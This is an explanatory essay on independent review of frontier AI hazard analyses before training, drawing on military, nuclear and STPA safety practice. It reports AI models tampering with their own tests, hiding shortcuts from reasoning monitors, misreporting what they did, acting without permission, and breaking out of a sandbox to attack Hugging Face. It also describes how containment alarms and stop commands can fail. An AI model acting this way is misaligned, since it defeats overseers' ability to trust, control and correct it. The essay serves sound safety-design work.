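# Independent review of frontier AI developers' hazard analyses before designs are fixed

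## What is a preliminary hazard analysis, and who reviews one?

A preliminary hazard analysis is an early study of a planned system's hazards, their causes, their severity and the safeguards the design needs. Engineers write it while they can still change the design cheaply, often before any part of the system exists. Contracts for United States military equipment can require one, and a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States must submit a similar but broader document before it receives a construction permit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-established literature on hazard analysis and system safety engineering that has had limited application to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It also warns that some safety practices emerging in the industry may undermine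 established risk management.

### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, describes a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A definition that suits both software and machinery is that a hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm in unfavourable conditions. A hazard can therefore exist without causing harm, as when a staircase is wet but nobody falls.

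In hazard analysis, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The ISO/IEC guide divides probability into how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the harmful event is, and what chance people have to avoid or limit the harm. General management standards define risk more broadly. As Ziosi and colleagues note, they count any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects, so a company's risk register could list a late product launch beside an injury.

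A safeguard is anything that removes a hazard or lowers its risk. Some risk usually remains afterwards, and engineers call this the residual risk.

The row below is an invented entry from the analysis of a passenger lift that a manufacturer has designed but not built.

| Hazard | Cause | Effect | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift car can move while its doors are open | A faulty sensor signals "closed" to the controller | The moving car crushes a passenger in the doorway | Catastrophic | Doors that physically complete the motor's power circuit when they close, so that a sensor reading alone cannot start the car |

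"Catastrophic" is the highest of four severity categories in the Department of Defense standard and covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and losses of $10 million or more. The analyst adds a probability level and reads the overall risk from a matrix. If a catastrophic mishap is "occasional", meaning likely to happen sometime in the life of the item, the risk is High. If it is "remote", meaning unlikely but possible, the risk is Serious, and if it is "improbable", the risk is Medium. Under the standard, measured frequencies are preferable to these verbal descriptions, which are used where no measurements exist. A novel system seldom has a failure record, so the probability levels are often the weakest part of an early analysis.

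The choice of safeguard matters more for the timing of a review. The standard ranks five kinds from most to least effective: choosing a design that eliminates the hazard, changing the design to make the mishap rarer or milder, adding engineered devices that interrupt the sequence, installing warnings, and relying on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment. For the gravest hazards it advises against using the last kind alone, which would include a notice telling passengers to stand clear of the lift doors. ISO/IEC justify a similar ranking on the grounds that protection built into a product tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. The two most effective kinds change the design itself. Redrawing a motor circuit is cheap for the lift manufacturer at the drawing stage but expensive once the lifts are in buildings,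 and by then a warning notice may seem the reasonable option.

### What "preliminary" leaves open

Military practice separates the early analysis from a later safety assessment report. The early analysis contains first estimates of risk and possible safeguards, based on the best data available, including accident records from similar systems. The later report comes before the system is tested or operated, before the next contract phase, or when the contract ends. It sets out what the tests found, which risks the responsible authority has formally accepted, and whether the system is ready to proceed. For example, the lift manufacturer's early analysis would state that the door circuit needs an interlock, and the later report should contain evidence that the interlock works.

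Nuclear regulation is more exact about what an applicant may postpone. eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, allows a preliminary safety analysis report to include parts of the design that are not fully developed. If the applicant has not yet shown that a design feature meets its safety criteria, the report must include a plan of analysis, research, testing or operating experience that gives reasonable confidence that the applicant will show this by the time it applies for an operating licence. A second, longer-standing rule, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, requires the regulator to have reasonable assurance that the applicant will settle the open safety questions by the latest completion date in the application. Under that rule, a construction permit does not approve the safety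 of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the permit includes it. The regulator cannot issue an operating licence until it has received the complete final report and judged the final design.

So an applicant may leave a question unanswered if the report states the question and gives a plan and a date for answering it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a reactor's preliminary report covers much more than hazards, including the site, quality assurance and emergency plans. The approach also requires that applicants be able to write a credible research plan, which is less certain for AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

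Their paper concerns a different document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its four components are objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all of this holds. One illustrative objective in the paper is that the probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

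A hazard analysis, by contrast, identifies how the planned system could cause harm and what the design must therefore do. It need not claim that these requirements are sufficient. The two documents are complementary, since a safety case that overlooks a hazard is incomplete, however sound the rest of its argument. They can also overlap in timing. Buhl and colleagues report that some industries start a safety case before development and revise it throughout the system's life. They suggest that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run, although their main example is deployment. They also note critics' complaint that safety cases can give false assurance, and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

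### How a developer makes a frontier model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights until the network predicts a very large body of text and other data well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure or human raters grade the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach a model to hold a helpful conversation, or to work as an agent that writes and runs software over many steps. The developer's staff may then use the model internally, sometimes for the company's research. The developer then releases the model in a product, offers other companies' software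 a paid connection to it, or publishes the weights. These stages can overlap, since a developer may begin internal use during training and may train a model further after release.

Hazards can arise well before release. For example, a developer might plan an eight-week reinforcement-learning run for a software agent that uses tools inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions away from outside systems. A preliminary hazard analysis might list an unintended route from the sandbox to the internet, and a scoring procedure that gives high marks to an agent that tampers with its own tests. Both are features of the plan, so a careful reader could find either one before training begins.

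### Evaluator, auditor, regulator, review body

Discussions of "third-party assessment" in AI often run together jobs that have different objects and end in different decisions.

| Role | What it examines | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | A trained model, or a checkpoint (a copy saved part-way through training) | What the model can do, and how it behaves under test |
| Auditor | Records and conduct, compared with a stated policy or standard | Whether the developer did what the policy or standard requires |
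| Regulator | Applications, reports and conduct, compared with the law | Whether to permit, restrict or penalise |
| Standing review body | The developer's hazard analysis and the design it describes | Which gaps or faults to record as findings |

Here, a standing review body is a permanent organisation, independent of the developer, with its own technical staff and outside experts on call. A finding is its written conclusion about a gap or fault in the analysis. In the invented example, an evaluator would test the agent, an auditor would check that the developer had held the safety meetings its policy required, and the review body would assess whether the list of hazards was complete and whether the planned sandbox would contain the agent. None of these roles replaces the others, since an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a policy that never mentions the sandbox.

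Buhl and colleagues observe that a regulator sometimes both reviews a safety case and makes the decision that depends on it. US reactor licensing separates these roles. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of construction permits*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may issue a permit only after it has received a report from a committee of reactor safety advisers.

### When outsiders are brought in now

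AI companies' published safety policies give outsiders a smaller role, mostly late in the process. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve contain some form of accountability and nine cover when evaluations take place, but the passages on outside assessment are much less detailed.

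OpenAI's policy has the clearest clause on outside testing, which it ties to deployment. If OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to outside tests of safeguards. In version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic promised to seek expert input on its capability and safeguard assessments and to commission a roughly annual third-party review. That review was an audit in the sense above, since it covered only procedural compliance and excluded substantive outcomes. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, commits to a yearly external review of its framework, which also covers the policy rather than any one model's design. Meta will involve external experts "where appropriate". The accountability passages that METR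 quotes from Amazon, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI don't mention an outside assessor.

Many companies have not promised outside testing at any particular time, so the industry has not clearly settled on testing just before release. When a policy does give outsiders a defined technical task, they usually help measure a model's capabilities or test its safeguards, usually for a decision about deployment. California's SB 53 also ties disclosure to deployment, requiring large developers to disclose the extent of third-party involvement before or at that point.

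The companies' own tests start earlier. Microsoft's policy calls for assessments during pretraining, when pretraining ends, and before deployment. Amazon also evaluates models during training, and Meta begins with an early checkpoint. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its highest capability threshold, regardless of release plans. Eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting development. These are real commitments, but a capability test requires a model. By the time a first checkpoint exists, the developer has chosen the training tasks, the scoring procedure and the computing environment, and a disappointing result can show that something went wrong without showing which of those choices to change.

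Earlier review also has drawbacks. Before training starts, there are no test results, the plan may still change, and reviewers may spend time on hazards that never appear. An evaluator who arrives in week nine of the hypothetical project can at least measure what the agent has learned to do. Would an independent body that read the hazard analysis before week one have found faults worth fixing while the developer could still change the design?

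## Which choices in building a frontier model are hard to undo?

Whether an early review could help depends on when the developer's design freezes. Manufacturers use the term "design freeze" for the point after which engineers can change a design choice only at high cost or through a formal procedure. Even a passenger lift's design does not freeze all at once, because the building's architect needs the shaft's dimensions long before anyone needs the final control software.

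AI developers have no single date of this kind, because they don't send drawings to a factory and an engineer can sometimes rewrite a scoring procedure in an afternoon. But later stages of development build on earlier ones. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a fault in pretraining can pass into every version made from the same base model, which is the network before further training. AI development therefore has several partial freezes, at different times for different choices.

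### Choices that pretraining settles

The developer first chooses an architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts, and this affects whether people can read the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers run automated monitors over the text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than a model that leaves it out. A developer could instead choose an architecture that does more of its intermediate work in numbers that nobody can read. The developer would probably have to pretrain another model to reverse that choice after pretraining. A reviewer who saw the plan beforehand could ask for a comparison of the two designs, or for evidence that some other monitor works on the unreadable one.

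Developers can also accidentally lose readable reasoning later. If a grader marks down any chain of thought that mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. The Indian Express reports that, for this reason, OpenAI now recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders. The reinforcement-learning plan sets whether graders see the reasoning, so a reviewer can still change this after pretraining.

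The choice of pretraining data is also hard to undo. A developer that wants its model to know little about making pathogens can filter out the relevant documents before pretraining, though a crude filter also removes useful biology. After pretraining, the developer can train the model to refuse questions on the subject or try to erase the knowledge, but the surest way to remove it is to pretrain again on different data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model. A reviewer could inspect the filter's rules and a sample of what it missed before the run, but afterwards can mostly ask for tests and restrictions on use.

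The amount of computation is easier to adjust, because a developer can stop a training run early and keep the latest checkpoint. But the developer cannot recover the computing time already used, which could have gone to other projects. A reviewer could still influence the run's start date, maximum size and stopping conditions.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic recently moved the start of pretraining for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as calling six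 weeks "very substantial". UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and offset part of the loss. The case shows that a developer can address unfinished safeguards before pretraining, and roughly how much time that takes. However, Anthropic made the decision itself, so the case cannot show whether it would have accepted the same delay from an outside reviewer.

### Reinforcement learning, and what OpenAI kept of GPT-6.1 Astra

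In the invented eight-week project, the scoring procedure gives high marks to an agent that tampers with its own tests. Before week one, an engineer could correct the procedure in a few days. If the developer notices the fault in week six, it must either keep a model that has practised tampering for weeks and try to train the habit out, or return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work. The fault may also have spread to another model if the agent has written that model's training data or graded its answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that they can undo the effects.

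In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said it hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it.

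OpenAI therefore gave up one trained version and its release but kept the pretrained model, including its architecture, data and scale. It could still change the tasks, the graders and the amount of further training. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, which would mean that late testing worked as it should. The remarks Mowshowitz quotes describe the model's behaviour but not the training choice behind it. Better tasks may solve the problem if the reinforcement-learning tasks taught the model to mislead users, but if the base model contributed, its successors could inherit the tendency. A reviewer of the next run could ask for evidence about the cause, for example from a small trial that trains the same base model on different tasks.

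In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says it now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It wants this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star", but concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new properties emerge at each level of capability. Developers would check training data automatically and by hand, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. They would also set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop. Earlier that month, Altman said that OpenAI already wrote safety cases before reinforcement-learning runs that it expected to raise capabilities meaningfully, according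 to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He added that older safety frameworks had focused on the deployment of finished models.

The procedure includes some real checks. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague of the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The developer must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

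All three people with a veto work for the developer, although the guidelines also give auditors enough access to verify the safety case. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. They also leave out pretraining, where choices are the most expensive to reverse.

### Sandboxes, weights, internal use and release

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a sandbox can be hard to change, even though it is software. After its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold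 for longer. The new standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In mid-August many workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to upgraded environments. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

This is direct evidence that late changes to containment are expensive in AI development, but it comes from one company. OpenAI would also have spent something on stronger isolation at the outset, and Help Net Security doesn't estimate the difference. By November the company had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. For the invented developer, a similar rule would change the training tasks as well as the sandbox, since an agent that needs documentation from the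 web would have to use a stored copy. A reviewer could raise this before week one, while the developer is still choosing the tasks.

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, even if it improves its security afterwards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Companies have since done more. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though that count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. The best time for a reviewer to question the choice of cluster and the list of people with access to it is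 before the weights exist.

Internal use of a model is easier to stop than to undo. The developer can withdraw employees' access in minutes, but code the model wrote may already be in use, and training data it produced may have shaped a successor. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A reviewer at this stage could still limit the model's permissions or the projects it may work on.

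Developers' formal risk procedures do not always cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's more recent practice is broader. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that involved tools.

Release comes last, and how hard it is to reverse depends on how the model is released. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can patch or withdraw it, though doing so loses revenue and breaks products. If the developer has published the weights, other people have copies and it can no longer withdraw the model. A reviewer who first sees the project at this point can still ask for stronger safeguards, fewer users or a delay, but any other change would require the developer to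 return to an earlier stage.

### Does a late change always cost more?

Engineers often assume that a mistake costs far more to fix the later it is found. A 2004 NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* by Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, supports this assumption. It set the cost of fixing a requirements error at one unit if engineers find it while they are still writing the requirements. The cost rose to between 3 and 8 units in design, 7 to 16 in manufacturing, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system was in operation. The study combined several estimation methods and was aimed at large projects that mix hardware with software, such as spacecraft and military aircraft.

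Menzies and colleagues found no such pattern in a 2016 study of 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. Issues resolved in later phases did not consistently or substantially take more effort than issues resolved soon after they were introduced. The researchers suggested that the effect may be a historical relic that appears only in certain kinds of project. The teams they studied all followed a disciplined development method with frequent early checks, so the result may not carry over to less careful organisations. The study also measured only repair effort, not any damage a fault does before somebody finds it.

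Neither study looked at AI models, but a frontier project shares features with both kinds of work. Graders and monitoring scripts are ordinary software, and a fault in one may be no harder to correct later, provided that no model has trained on its output by then. Pretraining is more like the NASA projects, because the developer commits a large physical resource and must repeat the work to correct some errors. No amount of effort can retrieve stolen or published weights, so the cost of repair is hardly the right measure for them. The premise behind early review is therefore sound for part of the list and weak for the rest. A review body that treated every item as urgent before training would waste time on things that the developer could fix just as easily later.

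### Iteration, unknown capabilities and several gates

AI companies have long argued that they learn about a system by building it and letting people use it. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended a tight loop of learning and careful iteration on the grounds that most expert predictions had been wrong, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult". On this view, the design of a project that changes every week is never fixed, and a review before training examines a plan that will soon be out of date.

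The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises Pachocki's account of the abilities that appeared as models' perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and he tracks it on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of a chain of thought. Models below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. It would have been hard to predict that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A hazard analysis written before pretraining might leave them out for the same reason.

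It need not miss everything, though. People can notice that a sandbox has a route to the internet without predicting an agent's abilities. Developers can also rely only so far on learning from failures. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that fixing problems as they become apparent will not work once AI systems act autonomously.

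Reviewers can accommodate iteration by replacing a single freeze with several gates. Work may not continue past a gate until the developer has met stated conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a version of this. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system.

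OpenAI's own committees may review or oversee these decisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company has also brought in four outside assessors to look at training and internal use. The first transition, from research to internal deployment, happens after a model exists, so a full set of gates would have to begin earlier. The table below sketches such a set for the invented developer.

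| Gate (invented example) | Still cheap to change | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining the base model | Architecture, data filter, scale, choice of cluster | Monitors can read the reasoning of a small trial model, and the cluster meets the agreed security level |
| Before week one of reinforcement learning | Tasks, graders, network routes | Testers cannot reach the internet from the sandbox, and the grader gives no credit for tampering |
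| Checkpoint at the end of week four | The remaining four weeks of training | The agent does not tamper with tests, and its new abilities do not exceed what the sandbox was built for |
| Before employees use the agent | Permissions, permitted projects, logging | The developer can trace and remove the agent's output |
| Before release | Users, safeguards, timing | Safeguards hold under outside testing |

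The week-four gate is the main answer to the objection about unknown capabilities, because before week one the developer only has to decide which measurements would make it stop, not predict what the agent will be able to do. The arrangement has drawbacks. An idle cluster is expensive, and every gate gives managers a chance to approve a project without proper scrutiny. Conditions also have to be specific enough that a test could show they haven't been met, which is harder to achieve for "the model is aligned" than for "no packet leaves the sandbox".

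### Proposals to require assessment before training

Belfield outlined how a government might gradually introduce checks before frontier training runs. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a structured safety argument, with evidence about expected capabilities, details of information security and a plan for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment. Eventually, certain runs might need a regulator's approval in advance, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do.

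Belfield proposed selecting training runs for assessment by how much computation they use, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because governments often learn what a model can do only after training. He thought the extra burden would be small, since companies already plan such runs carefully and each can manage only one or two a year. The estimate of one or two a year looks dated for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that covered every substantial run would produce far more assessments than he expected.

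The idea now has support from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists risk assessment first among five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he would make assessments mandatory before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. The same article quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

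OpenAI made its own proposal within hours, in a short post titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Press reports of 1 December, including InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), are based on that post. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) dates it to 30 November and credits it to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. They propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI gives competition as its reason, saying that it paused training in September at a real cost without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards.

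The post does not specify the first threshold's value, who would check the safeguards, or what would happen to a company that ignored them. It favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from the company's internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that developers use different test data and that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A perplexity threshold could therefore help reviewers decide when to re-examine a base model, but it could miss abilities added by eight weeks of reinforcement learning.

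## What should the hazard analysis contain, and how would reviewers test it?

Before week one of the invented run, reviewers would have to read the hazard analysis, question the engineers who wrote it, and test whatever already exists, such as the sandbox. They would also have to decide for themselves what a good analysis looks like, since there is no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI yet (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*).

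### Ten parts, with a question for each

Older industries agree on most of what such a document should contain, and recent proposals for AI largely follow them.

| Part | What the developer writes down | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System description and boundary | The model, tools, computers, people and outside services, and where the system ends | What outside the boundary could the agent reach anyway? |
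| Intended use | The purpose of the run and who may use its checkpoints | What else will staff want to do with a promising checkpoint? |
| Harms counted | Whose losses count, and how small a loss counts | Who could suffer harm and doesn't appear here? |
| Hazards | States of the system that lead to harm in unfavourable conditions | What method produced this list, and what did the team reject? |
| Causes | Faults, decisions and mistaken beliefs behind each hazard | Could this happen with every part working as designed? |
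| Risk pathways | The sequence of events from hazard to harm | At which step could somebody still interrupt it? |
| Severity and likelihood | An estimate for each pathway, with its basis | Did somebody measure this, or judge it, and who? |
| Safeguards | Measures that remove the hazard or lower the risk | What could make two of these fail together? |
| Assumptions | Whatever must be true for the analysis to hold | How would the developer notice that it had stopped being true? |
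| Planned evidence | Tests, dates and pass marks | Which result would make the developer change the design? |

The boundary matters a great deal for a system that uses tools. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and cover less systematically how people connect and configure it. The invented agent uses the same model whether or not its sandbox contains a server that fetches software packages from the internet, but that server may give the agent a way out. A reviewer who notices that the system description omits the package server can report the omission as a finding without reading the rest of the analysis.

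AI researchers differ on which harms to count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to an influential proposal for AI safety cases that covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether, under that rule, a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once the damage could be large enough. Recording hazard and severity separately avoids this problem. In the invented run, a grader that rewards tampering is a hazard even if the most likely result is a few weeks of wasted training, and the analyst then records how bad each outcome could be.

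*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends breaking risk pathways into discrete, measurable steps. The invented agent might lack a package, discover that the package server also forwards other requests, reach an outside computer, and log in with a password it finds there. Each step suggests a test or an alarm, which "agent escapes from sandbox" does not. Campos and colleagues add that a developer can do most of this work before the final training run, leaving only the measurements of the model and the open-ended search for new risks until later.

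Estimates of likelihood need a stated baseline. Developers often report how much risk a model adds to a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues list several in use, including human performance, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. If every developer compares each model with the last one, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising, so reviewers should also ask for the total. Evidence for safeguards is also thin, because many are recent and have little record of real-world use. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the list of risks include its scope, assumptions, methods and dated versions. Reviewers could use the old versions to see which hazards the team deleted, and ask why.

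### STPA, applied to a containment alarm

Failure mode and effects analysis, one long-established way for a developer to look for hazards and their causes, takes a system part by part and records how each part could fail and with what effect. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain that traditional methods have worked best when accidents come from broken components in machines that behave predictably and do not learn. An AI system, however, can contribute to an accident while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

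System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled rather than from its components. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based it on a theory that accidents happen when the people, teams and programs responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to do so. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

Analysts first agree on the losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the invented run, suppose they choose damage to other people's computers and theft of the model's weights. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. One is that agents keep running with their tools after an alarm has put their containment in doubt. No one has been harmed yet and the alarm may be false, but an agent that has found a way out could still use it. Analysts then restate each hazard as a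 constraint on the design. In this case, the constraint is that agents must not run with tools while their containment is in doubt.

The analysis should next describe the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. In the invented run, a research lead gives instructions to an on-call engineer, who can send a stop command to the scheduler, a program that starts and halts the agents. A monitor watches the sandbox's network traffic and sends alarms to the engineer, and a display shows whether traffic is normal. Each controller acts on a model of the system's state, which STPA calls its process model. If that model is wrong, the controller may give the wrong command even though no equipment has failed.

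The analysts then consider four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe: nobody gives it, giving it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough. For every unsafe control action they find, they write causal scenarios to explain how it could happen. The table gives one scenario for each.

| Unsafe control action (invented example) | Causal scenario | What the design would need |
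|---|---|---|
| Absent: the engineer does not stop the run after a real alarm | The monitor has raised eleven false alarms that week, and the engineer takes this one for the twelfth | The scheduler pauses the agents on any alarm, and people decide only about restarting |
| Harmful in itself: the stop halts the scheduler and the monitor, but not programs the agents have already started | The designers assumed that everything an agent starts would end with its session | The stop switches off the agents' virtual machines from outside, and the monitor runs elsewhere |
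| Late: the stop comes forty minutes after the alarm | The engineer needs the research lead's approval, and the lead is asleep | The engineer on call may stop the run alone |
| Wrongly withdrawn: the research lead lifts the stop before anybody has found the route | The display has returned to normal | A restart needs a written explanation of the alarm and the consent of someone outside the training team |

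The case where someone wrongly withdraws a stop is easy to overlook. A halted sandbox sends no traffic, so the display returns to normal whether or not anyone has closed the route out. The monitor and display both work correctly and the lead makes a reasonable decision on the information available, but the agents restart with the route still open.

An automatic pause is an engineered device, which ranks above a written procedure in the Department of Defense's order of safeguards. But if false alarms keep halting an expensive run, somebody will want to make the monitor less sensitive, so the analysts should also examine the command to change its settings. Reviewers could test the pause before week one by simulating an escape at three in the morning and timing how long the agents take to stop.

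### What STPA has found in frontier AI, and how it compares with workshops

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on a published sketch of a safety case. The sketch concerns an AI agent that a company uses for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Mylius treated the whole company as the system and placed the internet outside its boundary. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then focused on one hazard, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He mapped the commands that pass between users, monitors, auditors and the staff who run the safeguards, and then wrote causal scenarios for four of the unsafe control actions he found.

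One of them closely resembles the late stop in the invented run. The safeguards team detects an attempt to take data out but delays the shutdown, because the company is under pressure to finish a project and the team lacks the authority to overrule research managers. In another, a bug stops a command from wiping the agent's memory, and nobody has built a check that the memory is gone. The agent might also persuade a human auditor that suspicious code is harmless, or leave itself notes in ordinary files that survive each wipe. The bug is the only one of these problems that is a component failure in the usual sense.

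Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. His trial makes this plausible but doesn't really test it, because the sketch's writers never intended it to be exhaustive and no second team analysed the same system by another method. He accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. All six losses he considers are the company's own, such as lost intellectual property or a damaged reputation. He notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, and an independent body would presumably insist on including them.

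By his account, developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Workshops do bring in knowledge that a diagram lacks. For example, a specialist in network attacks may know a trick with package servers that the sandbox's designers don't. But if the minutes don't mention a stop that somebody lifts too early, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether the experts dismissed it or never thought of it. In an STPA table, the omission would show as an empty cell. A developer that prefers workshops could still work systematically and give reviewers a record to check. In a hazard and operability study, participants apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and record what could follow.

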